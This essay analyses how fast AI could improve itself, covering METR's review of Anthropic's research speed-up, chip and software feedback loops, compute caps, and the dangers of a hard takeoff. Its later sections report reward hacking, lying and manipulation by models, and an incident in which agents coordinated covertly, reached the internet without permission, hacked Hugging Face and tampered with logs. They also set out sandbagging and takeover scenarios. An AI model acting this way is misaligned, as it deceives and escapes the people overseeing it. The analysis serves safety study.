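Code output might be a better guide than opinions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. The calculation assumes that code is no wordier than it was before 2025 and that each line is worth as much. Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

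METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, chips for experiments or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in the finding. Even if the finding is right, a year without a bottleneck at a company that keeps adding chips is weak evidence about a company that has stopped getting new ones.

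### What readers can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove private information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It wanted to keep other developers from learning details that could help them move faster. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the investigation, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the reasons for the 80% estimate are among the missing parts (Cotra, 2026). Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the question that matters most for recursive self-improvement. According to METR, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations even with the private data.

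Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the day of publication, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of the conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

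Anthropic has a reason to care whether the true number is just below or just above 2. A threshold in its safety policy applies once progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI plausibly caused the increase. In August, Anthropic published a document stating that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. But the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and described a higher figure as plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

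METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR thought the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration. By early November, Anthropic had acknowledged in its stock market filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

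### Faster progress on a growing stock of chips

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute was still growing, though, so the company didn't speed up on fixed hardware.

Suppose a company's training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, so its effective compute grows 9-fold in one year and 81-fold in two. To achieve that 81-fold growth in one year while training compute still only triples, the company would have to make its algorithms 27 times as efficient, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress. Cotra similarly estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

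If the same company had received no new chips that year but its algorithms had still improved 27-fold, it would have made one and a half years of progress at the old pace instead of two. This is a best case, because some of the 27-fold gain might have come from experiments on the new chips, and some might work only in larger training runs. METR's published statement about the cause also concerns training compute, not the chips that run experiments or AI assistants.

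Cotra then estimates how much faster AI must be making Anthropic's researchers. If labour and experiments matter equally and σ is 1, research labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's contribution, she uses a speed-up of 2 to 3, which implies 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises this to about 10 because the company has been using up easy ideas faster. A researcher with a tenfold gain would in effect have ten working days in each calendar day, which is more useful than having ten assistants to coordinate.

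Her figure is close to the 12-fold gain that employees reported, but their answers are too unreliable to confirm it. Her calculation also assumes that σ is 1, and the dispute over experiments is about the value of σ. If σ is 0.5 with equal weights, extra labour can at most double research effort, so AI couldn't have made algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast by adding labour alone. If METR is right about the acceleration and its cause, either σ is higher than 0.5 or AI has also made experiments cheaper. This is evidence against the most pessimistic estimates of the experiment bottleneck, but not against a σ of 0.7, which would let extra labour increase research effort up to fivefold.

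Making two years of progress in one year is still slower than the three years in one that would probably count as a hard takeoff. Whether the pace will keep rising matters more. A one-time jump in research labour could explain a doubled pace without any self-sustaining acceleration. Cotra notes that the benefit from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace, because the difficulty of finding new ideas now rises faster while the human workforce grows at about the old rate.

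The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas object that each unit of progress is becoming more expensive. METR's headline number measures progress per year, not per dollar. If Anthropic had to more than double its research spending to double its pace, much of the speedup might come from the extra money rather than the feedback loop. Rising costs alone don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration, because the return to research already includes them.

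Some observers have extrapolated from the acceleration anyway. Cotra writes that if it compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, sooner than most outside researchers had projected, including the AI 2027 team. thezvi considers the measured speed-up several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. The same post quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd from Anthropic's data on automation, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and has plausibly taken over nearly all of it by the end of that year. These forecasts depend on the acceleration continuing, which is disputed, and one increase in pace isn't enough to show whether another will follow.

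### Why the estimates differ

The published figures for the acceleration differ partly because they cover different models. Anthropic reported a 1.7-fold acceleration with its Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the company hadn't released. Those unreleased models make it much harder to argue that there was a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and no other change in the rate. Thezvi points out that someone could still argue this from the public models alone.

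| What the figure covers | Speed compared with before | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure from the Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7× | Infobae |
| Anthropic's index, with newer unreleased models | 1.9× (1.5–2.8×) | thezvi |
| METR's range under other methods of analysis | 1.1–2.9× | Lorica |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× | Bot Mutiny |
| METR's overall judgement about Anthropic | about 2× (1.3–3× possible) | thezvi |

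METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would account for part of the measured acceleration by making its later growth look steeper. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The choice of tasks also affects the results. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index includes more coding and other autonomous work by AI agents, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch's index at the high end. He would watch Anthropic's index most closely, because he thinks coding matters more for starting a feedback loop. But both kinds of task have answers that a computer can check, and Infobae reports that METR itself thinks the index may therefore exaggerate the real improvement.

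Cunningham and colleagues explain how these measures could diverge for a long time. AI might rapidly get better at the narrow skills that improve algorithms while barely improving at work that is hard to check, such as judging which research direction is worth years of effort. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate without broad ability doing the same, and that alone wouldn't be a hard takeoff.

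The baseline period can also change the result. Infobae reports METR's warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make doubling it less remarkable. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026), published in April, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. People can therefore speed up progress by developing a new kind of model, even if AI isn't yet doing much of the research. METR's finding differs from Epoch's because METR judges that AI is now the main cause of the acceleration, and Anthropic removed the evidence supporting that judgement.

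Better capability tests alone may not resolve this. On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on public models whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Even a perfectly accurate score for each new model would mix the effects of better algorithms, more chips and more human effort.

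In a more direct test, an AI company could give one research team a fixed number of chips for training, experiments and AI assistants, while letting it use each new model the company develops. Every few months, the team would measure how much training compute it needs to reach the same level of performance. If each halving of that amount takes less time than the last, better software is accelerating progress without more hardware. If the halving time shortens once and then lengthens again, the team has had a one-time gain from AI assistance. If other teams speed up only when they receive more chips, hardware growth accounts for more of the progress than one would infer from METR's headline number.

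## How much would faster or slower hardware growth change a takeoff?

AI companies are still adding chips and would probably keep doing so during a takeoff. Even if a hard takeoff can happen without new hardware, more chips could start it sooner, make it faster or keep it going after software improvements run out. AI could also help design and build those chips, which would make hardware growth part of the feedback loop.

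### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguishes three ways for AI to speed up its own improvement. The software loop, which drives a software intelligence explosion, needs no new chips. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines TSMC uses. Existing factories then make better chips, which run more and better AI researchers. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, so the number of chips grows too.

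| Loop | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone sustains acceleration | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | 6 factors of ten |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 5 factors of ten, or 14 using all the sun's energy |

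The chances are rough judgements, and they leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

Forethought expects AI to automate the loops in the order the table lists them. AI companies own the data and workflows they need to automate their own research. Chip specialists mostly work outside AI companies, pass on much of their skill through apprenticeship, and have to test their ideas in the physical world. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

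The loops most likely to accelerate are therefore also the slowest. Factories can start making a new chip design within weeks, but replacing the existing stock takes much longer. Forethought estimated that making as many chips as already exist takes about 12 months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, and at that rate it would take about nine months. A one-year takeoff would leave time for about one cycle of the chip technology loop, and none of the chip production loop unless AI first made construction much faster.

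If software alone is too weak, adding chip technology raises Forethought's estimated chance of acceleration to 75%, and adding chip production raises it to 90%. In its "gradual" scenario, acceleration requires all three feedback loops (software, chip technology and chip production), and progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024. Effective compute eventually doubles within months, but AI might already be far beyond human ability by then, which would make the takeoff soft. In the "bumpy" scenario, software improvements increase effective compute about a thousandfold before slowing down, and the hardware loops take over later. The software stage alone would equal about three years of progress at the previous rate of roughly tenfold a year. If that stage took less than a year, it would probably count as a hard takeoff.

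### When weak loops add up

Two loops that would each fizzle out can sustain each other. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips. Its research capacity is A · H, where A is the level of software and H is the performance of the chips. Each field has its own return to research, r_A and r_H. In steady growth, the growth rates g are

g_A = r_A · (g_A + g_H) and g_H = r_H · (g_A + g_H)

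Adding the two equations shows that steady growth requires r_A + r_H = 1. If the sum is higher, progress accelerates. Software progress with a return of 0.7 would slow down by itself, and so would chip progress with a return of 0.5, but together their returns add up to 1.2, so progress would accelerate. According to Forethought, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has historically led to about five doublings in computing power per dollar. It expects the return from extra thinking alone to be lower, but still above 1.

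*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a network of research sectors and adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads fast enough. Explosive growth might therefore need little automation outside software, but six years is much longer than a hard takeoff.

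The economic loop also works for a single company: better AI brings in revenue, which buys chips and data, which make the AI better. Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition for self-sustaining acceleration to include it. Three terms now have to add up to more than 1:

research loop + training purchases + research purchases > 1

The term for the research loop is the product of three elasticities from the earlier condition. The term for training purchases is the effect of capability on revenue multiplied by the effect of training compute and data on capability. The term for research purchases is the product of four factors: the effect of capability on revenue, the effect of algorithms on capability, the return to research, and the share of research spending that goes to compute.

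Cunningham and colleagues leave the estimate to future work, but their figures allow a rough one. A 9% gain in research productivity per ECI point gives the research loop a strength of about 0.6. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year while the best models have gained 14 points a year, so each point has come with about 8% more revenue. Multiplying this by 6.5, the effect of training compute on capability, gives training purchases a strength of 0.5, not counting data. If two-thirds of research spending goes to compute, research purchases add another 0.3, for a total strength of 1.4. If better models caused only half of the revenue growth, the total would be about 1.

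This calculation probably overstates the economic loop, because the 9% is probably too high and investors rather than customers pay for much of what AI companies spend. One company can also buy more chips without raising their price much, but the whole industry can't. So far, the chip market doesn't show an accelerating loop. Epoch AI found that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The loop is also slow, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. It could speed up AI progress over several years, but within a single year, companies would mostly be using chips they had ordered before the takeoff began.

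### Better chips and more chips

Moore's law is about better chips, but AI companies have mostly grown by buying more of them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives three growth rates that fit together:

- Training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.
- The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year.
- AI chips have delivered 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year since 2023.

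The last two multiply to about 5.2, close to the growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for roughly three-quarters of that growth and better chips for the other quarter. Some of the spending pays for longer training runs rather than larger clusters. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, and says compute could grow more slowly after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

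Some sceptics argue that the end of Moore's law rules out an intelligence explosion. Transistors can't shrink forever, processor clock speeds levelled off long ago, and each new generation of chips costs more to develop. They reason that if exponential growth in computing produced modern AI, AI progress will slow when that growth ends.

If chips stopped improving but spending kept rising, training compute would still grow 3.5-fold a year. With algorithms improving threefold a year, effective compute would at first grow 10.5-fold a year instead of 15-fold, a drop of only 13% on a logarithmic scale. Growth in performance per dollar also shows no sign of ending yet. Performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, though unevenly. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Forethought thinks current chip technology could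 improve another hundredfold, and that other designs could improve it about a millionfold before reaching a physical limit on the energy each operation needs.

The sceptics have a better case about the long run. Spending can't grow 3.5-fold a year for long, because after five years each training run would cost about 500 times as much. Once spending levels off, hardware growth would come mainly from better chips, so the end of Moore's law would stop most of it. This would slow gradual AI progress much more than a software intelligence explosion.

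### What limits the supply of chips?

*Power.* The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City uses. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in *The Economist* cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

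Memory often limits how many AI workers a chip can run, so Epoch AI built an index that counts memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as operations per second. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The number of artificial researchers that companies could run may therefore be growing faster than raw computing power.

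In June, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Investment in computing infrastructure had already doubled to 1.4% of American GDP. If new computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power as the year before, spending grows about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, investment would pass 10% of GDP in about four years, so the trend must slow fairly soon unless AI also makes the economy grow much faster. But Epoch AI's study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

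None of these limits would stop hardware growth within the next year, but they could easily stop it over ten years. They therefore matter most for takeoffs that need the chip production loop.

### If the supply froze

Suppose that no new AI chips enter service anywhere. Epoch AI used to summarise the growth of training compute as four- to fivefold a year. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, software's share of the growth in effective compute, in logarithms, is

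ln 3 / (ln 3 + ln 4.5) = 1.10 / 2.60 ≈ 42%

If training compute stopped growing, algorithms would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast (1/0.42) to keep up the old pace. With Epoch AI's newer figure of fivefold growth in training compute, software's share falls to 41% and the required speed-up rises to about 2.5 times.

The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. If the true halving time is 22 months, software accounts for only 19% of the growth and would have to improve more than five times as fast to make up for the missing chips. If it is 2 months, software accounts for 72% and would have to improve only 1.4 times as fast.

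Cotra estimated that Anthropic's algorithms were already improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. By that estimate alone, a freeze would return the company to roughly its pace of 2024 and 2025, but the freeze would affect training and research at different times. Final training runs use only about a tenth to a quarter of R&D compute at the companies with known figures, so a company could make its runs four to ten times as large by taking chips from other research. This would make up for about 11 to 17 months of lost hardware growth. But moving the chips would leave fewer for experiments and AI researchers, so algorithms would improve more slowly. Any gains that appear only in ever larger training runs would also stop.

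A takeoff depends much less on new chips than ordinary progress does. In the next table, a normal year is one in which training compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold. The table shows the factor by which algorithmic progress would have to speed up to fit one, three or ten normal years of progress into a single year.

| Growth in training compute during the year | One year of progress | Three years | Ten years |
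|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 7.4 | 25 |
| 2.6-fold, like the world's chip stock | 1.6 | 6.5 | 24 |
| 5-fold, the recent trend | 1 | 5.9 | 23 |
| 25-fold, twice the trend | 0 (chips are enough) | 4.5 | 22 |

If a hard takeoff means three years of AI progress in one, halting hardware growth raises the required speed-up in software progress from 5.9 times to 7.4 times. That makes a hard takeoff more difficult but doesn't rule it out. Forethought's figure without hardware growth was six times, because it attributed a larger share of recent progress to software. If a hard takeoff means ten years of progress in one, even doubling the rate of hardware growth makes little difference to the required speed-up.

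New chips would also speed up the research itself, an effect the table leaves out. In the growth equation, the pace of progress is proportional to C^λ. If the number of chips, C, grows 2.6-fold in a year and λ is 0.5, research is about 1.6 times as fast by the end of the year as it would be without new chips. The effect doesn't depend on σ, because a company can split the new chips between experiments and AI researchers. This speed-up is far smaller than the eightfold one that Forethought expects from full automation.

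### Would a cap on compute prevent a takeoff?

Governments could try to prevent a takeoff by limiting how fast the stock of chips grows, how many chips anyone may use, how large a training run may be, or what research people and AI systems may do. If a software intelligence explosion is possible, these limits would have very different effects.

A cap on hardware growth would mostly allow more time before a takeoff. It could delay the first AI able to automate research, and would leave a smaller hardware overhang when that AI arrived. But once the takeoff had begun, capping growth at, say, 20% a year would raise the speed-up needed for a hard takeoff only from 5.9 to about 7.2.

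A low enough cap on the stock of chips could slow the takeoff itself. With a tenth as many chips, every step in the growth equation would take 10^λ times as long. If λ is 0.5, a 12-month takeoff would stretch to just over three years, which many people would call soft. Progress that was going to accelerate would still accelerate, though. A later cap would allow a faster takeoff. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be about 46 times as large in four years, and the same takeoff would then run almost seven times as fast as on today's chips.

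A cap on the computing power used in training runs weakens as algorithms improve. Suppose the cap is a hundredth of what the first dangerous system would need with today's methods. If algorithms improve threefold a year, developers could build that system under the cap after about four years. If automated research made that progress ten times as fast, they could do it in about five months. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, perhaps every few weeks during a takeoff.

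In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined whether compute caps would slow the search for better algorithms. He catalogued 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the total computation and hardware speed used to develop each one. He concluded that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow innovation dramatically. But the compute requirements of innovations that used significant resources doubled every year. If this continued under a fixed cap, developers could run only half as many such projects each year as the year before.

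These figures may overstate the compute that innovation requires, since researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to run small experiments. But the catalogue covers only pretraining, so it can't show how much compute was needed to develop reasoning models or new kinds of reinforcement learning.

Limits on algorithmic research would act directly on the software loop. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), where Barnett works, has proposed an international agreement led by the United States and China. It would limit training runs, track AI chips and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. If software can take off on existing chips, the agreement depends on the research ban, because the other measures would leave the loop intact.

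A ban on research is also much harder to enforce than limits on hardware, because satellites can spot a large data centre but not a better algorithm stored on a laptop. If good ideas need little compute, as Barnett's own evidence suggests, the ban is necessary, but secret research is also easy. Chips are hard to track too. In September 2026, Epoch AI's public database, which relies on satellite images and permits, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Inspectors with legal access could do better. But if the agreement later collapsed, whoever had broken the research ban could run their improved algorithms on all the chips the agreement had kept idle.

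The agreement's supporters could answer that inspectors don't need to find every researcher. A secret team with 100 H100s could run about 100 copies of a trillion-parameter model, while a large cluster could run tens of thousands. The team might discover useful algorithms, but its takeoff would start slowly. With λ at 0.5, a team with a thousandth of a leading company's chips would need about 32 years for a takeoff that would take the company one year. With λ at 0.3, it would need about eight years.

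## Why is a hard takeoff thought to be especially dangerous?

Limiting chips or research is costly, so the case for doing it depends on how dangerous a takeoff would be. The argument that a hard takeoff would be especially dangerous has five premises:

1. AI passes human ability quickly, in a hard takeoff.
2. Its goals are not reliably the ones its developers intended. This doesn't need speed, because a training method that produces the wrong goals does so at any pace.
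3. People have no time to find the fault and correct it. This needs speed, unless the AI hides the fault well enough to pass years of tests.
4. One AI system or one developer gains a decisive lead. Speed makes this much more likely, though a company could also build up such a lead over decades.
5. The loss of control is permanent. This doesn't need speed. It depends on whether people could ever take power back.

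If all five are true, the result is an existential catastrophe.

An argument with this many steps is easy to overrate. Someone who thinks each premise is 80% likely, given the earlier ones, should think the conclusion is only about 33% likely. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam rejects the first premise because he expects very rapid progress but no runaway. If he is right, AI could still be dangerous, because it could have the wrong goals and people could permanently lose control.

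### What speed adds

Developers test safety methods on the models they have, then rely on the ones that work when they build the next model. Suppose a company makes ten years of progress in one year and needs three months to train each model. Each model would be two and a half years of progress ahead of the last. That is almost as large a jump as from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and nobody could have learned much about controlling ChatGPT by testing GPT-2.

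Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements to train models. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe how a model could end up with the wrong goals. Developers reward models for high scores, so the models learn to pursue high scores as a goal, and increasingly they cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead.

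In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano says that better scoring and fixes for known ways of cheating should help with the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. A few generations might last years at the old pace, but only months in a hard takeoff. After that, AI systems would have to find the rest of the solution while the takeoff was under way.

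People would also do less of the checking. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* was published in September 2026 by Alan Chan and 21 co-authors, including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They warn that as AI takes over research, people could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to spot problems. An AI with the wrong goals could then "poison" the development of its successors, for example by passing its goals on to them.

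AI agents have already got around their developers' controls. OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests that each was supposed to complete alone. Instead, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Christiano thinks a takeover attempt would follow almost the same course. The main differences are that these agents didn't treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

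Christiano also thinks humanity might struggle to recover if a far more capable model, a "GPT-10", did the same thing. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, suspects that many people don't believe this, and lists several ways such an incident could end better. For example, the AI might get its reward and lose interest in controlling anything else, or people might notice before the damage became irreversible. They are more likely to notice in time if events take months rather than days.

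Governments may also react too late. Legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up, so they would have to be in place before the takeoff. In an example from Chan and colleagues, AI could speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient. The problem may be smaller in cybersecurity, where AI can speed up both attack and defence.

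Speed can also turn a small lead into a large one. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. If the leader started to progress ten times as fast and everyone else followed the same path four months later, that four-month lag would equal 40 months of progress at the old pace.

A lead that large might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for enough superiority in technology and other resources to dominate the world. A state slightly ahead in military research could end up far ahead, and rivals who saw this coming might attack first. But 40 months of AI progress wouldn't necessarily bring 40 months of military progress, because turning better AI into power takes experiments, special materials and factories, which may not speed up nearly as much.

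Finally, hardware does affect the risk in one way, because outsiders would find it harder to detect a hard takeoff that ran on existing chips. Satellites can spot a new data centre, but not a company switching its existing chips to different work. Companies also use their best research systems internally first. Chan and colleagues add that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what companies have to report.

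Rapid AI progress could also help safety, because AI systems could accelerate safety research and help governments respond. They might become superhuman in a few narrow fields long before they are superhuman in general. But AI tends to improve fastest at work that a computer can check, and nobody has a way to automatically check whether a system has the goals its developers intended.

### Would one project pull ahead?

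In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mainly about whether one project could gain a decisive lead. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools unusually good at improving each other. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working, and why the same story should be more plausible for a small team of AIs.

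The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968, his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had seen the future of computing in more detail than almost anyone, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. The tools hadn't made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

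Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly agreed on what affects the size of a winner's lead. It grows if early success makes later success easier, if a few crucial choices determine quality, or if resources are easy to seize and defend. It shrinks if competitors can copy each other or depend on each other as suppliers. Hanson pointed out that the present form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while farming and industry spread much more evenly. He attributed this more even spread mainly to information leaking more easily, which he found reassuring about the future.

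Yudkowsky added another factor, "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this, together with early wins helping later ones, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. He also noted that an AI could seize poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against other AIs. Hanson wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and didn't see why AIs would benefit more from early success than a team of people with good tools.

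Both sides can point to evidence from 2026. The leaks Hanson described do happen, since open models follow the best closed ones within months. The leading companies also depend on the same few chip suppliers, and none of them has most of the world's AI computing power. But Engelbart's team was small, whereas a company with 100,000 artificial researchers would have its own large community of tool builders. It could find thousands of small insights without publishing any, though its tools would still have fewer outside users to reveal their faults.

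Theft could keep a lead from lasting. Christiano expects that if an American company developed superintelligence with today's security, China could steal it partway through the intelligence explosion. This would support Hanson's view about leaks, but the theft might make the outcome worse. A company that wanted to pause because its model was dangerous would be in a close race with whoever had stolen it. Competition between developers doesn't protect people if all their AI systems have the same fault, so a catastrophe doesn't require one developer to win.

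### Would smaller changes come first?

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about the related question of whether the world would get a milder version of the AI revolution before the extreme one. Christiano predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At the time, output was doubling about every 25 years, or growing by just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even his gradual takeoff would be much faster than any economic growth the world has seen.

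If Christiano is right, governments would notice the change before it became dangerous, and researchers could test AI that was slightly below human level. If Yudkowsky is right, researchers would have to solve the safety problem in advance, without trial and error. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a fast takeoff also has an advantage, because whoever had the first such AI would control the process and could take every precaution without having to persuade governments. A slow takeoff would leave the outcome to the usual competition between companies and states.

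Christiano argues that if people can build something impressive now, they could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier. A slightly worse version of a world-changing technology should still change the world quite a lot. The history of most technologies fits this. British economic output rose smoothly through the Industrial Revolution, and chess programs improved steadily.

Yudkowsky replied that some inventions work only once all the parts are in place. For example, no slightly worse atomic bomb destroyed part of a city a few years before Hiroshima. His favourite example is human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first step changed little, while the second led to language, mathematics and nuclear weapons.

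The second step took about seven million years, which is a short time in evolution. If 500 million years of animal evolution correspond to the history of AI since 1955, seven million years correspond to about one year. The essay itself calls this conversion "very very unlikely and forced".

Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a simple change that would have made them far better at both could fail to appear for millions of years. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they would find such a change early. Yudkowsky accepted that this should alter the curve of AI progress, but pointed out that evolution hadn't selected humans for building nuclear plants either. An ability that evolved for chipping stone axes and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough to build them.

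He also argued that smooth progress could look sudden. If an AI's effective IQ tripled every year, the rise from 5 to 15 would result in a minor paper, but the rise from 66 to 200 would change society completely. Regulation could also keep earlier systems from affecting the economy, as it has slowed self-driving cars. And a system that expected people to switch it off could pretend to be weaker than it was until it was strong enough to win.

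Yudkowsky expected a jump mainly because AI could improve itself. A mind running a million times as fast as a human would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so he saw no reason for it to take the usual year and a half to produce its next generation of computer chips. Christiano replied that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it.

The evidence from 2026 supports Christiano on that point. Coding assistants came first, followed by systems that, if METR is right, helped to double Anthropic's pace. But this intermediate stage has lasted only about two years, and world output has grown by far less than 19% in each of them. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled output within a year, Christiano would have been right about the order in which abilities appeared but wrong about how much economic warning people would get.

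### The warnings of late 2026

Christiano now thinks this could happen. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) described him in September as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff who now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term. In his first November lecture, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to 12 months, though much of the risk was further out. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as giving six to 18 months in the second lecture.

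Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems deciding what happens on Earth in the way people do now. Someone trying to stop them would have as little chance as one person trying to stop the American military. Häggström (2026) summarises the scenario Christiano has in mind in *Timelines are getting crazy short*. A swarm of agents inside an AI company gains control of the company and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of superhuman copies then take control of the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the American government.

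Christiano became more worried because of METR's recent report on Anthropic and how well AI had begun to do research in mathematics and computer science. He argues that the mathematical advances of October 2026 alone surpassed those of the previous decade, and asks what would happen if AI research went the same way. He concedes that AI research is messier and depends more on computing power. This weakens the comparison, because a mathematician can often check a proof without running large experiments. Outsiders also can't easily check METR's estimate.

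Christiano has changed his mind mostly about timing. In an earlier interview with him, Patel called his timelines "relatively modest", at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Christiano says progress has been much faster than he expected. But thezvi observes that, apart from the dates, Christiano describes a world very close to the one he might have described in 2016. Christiano hasn't adopted Yudkowsky's view that the decisive step will come without lesser versions before it.

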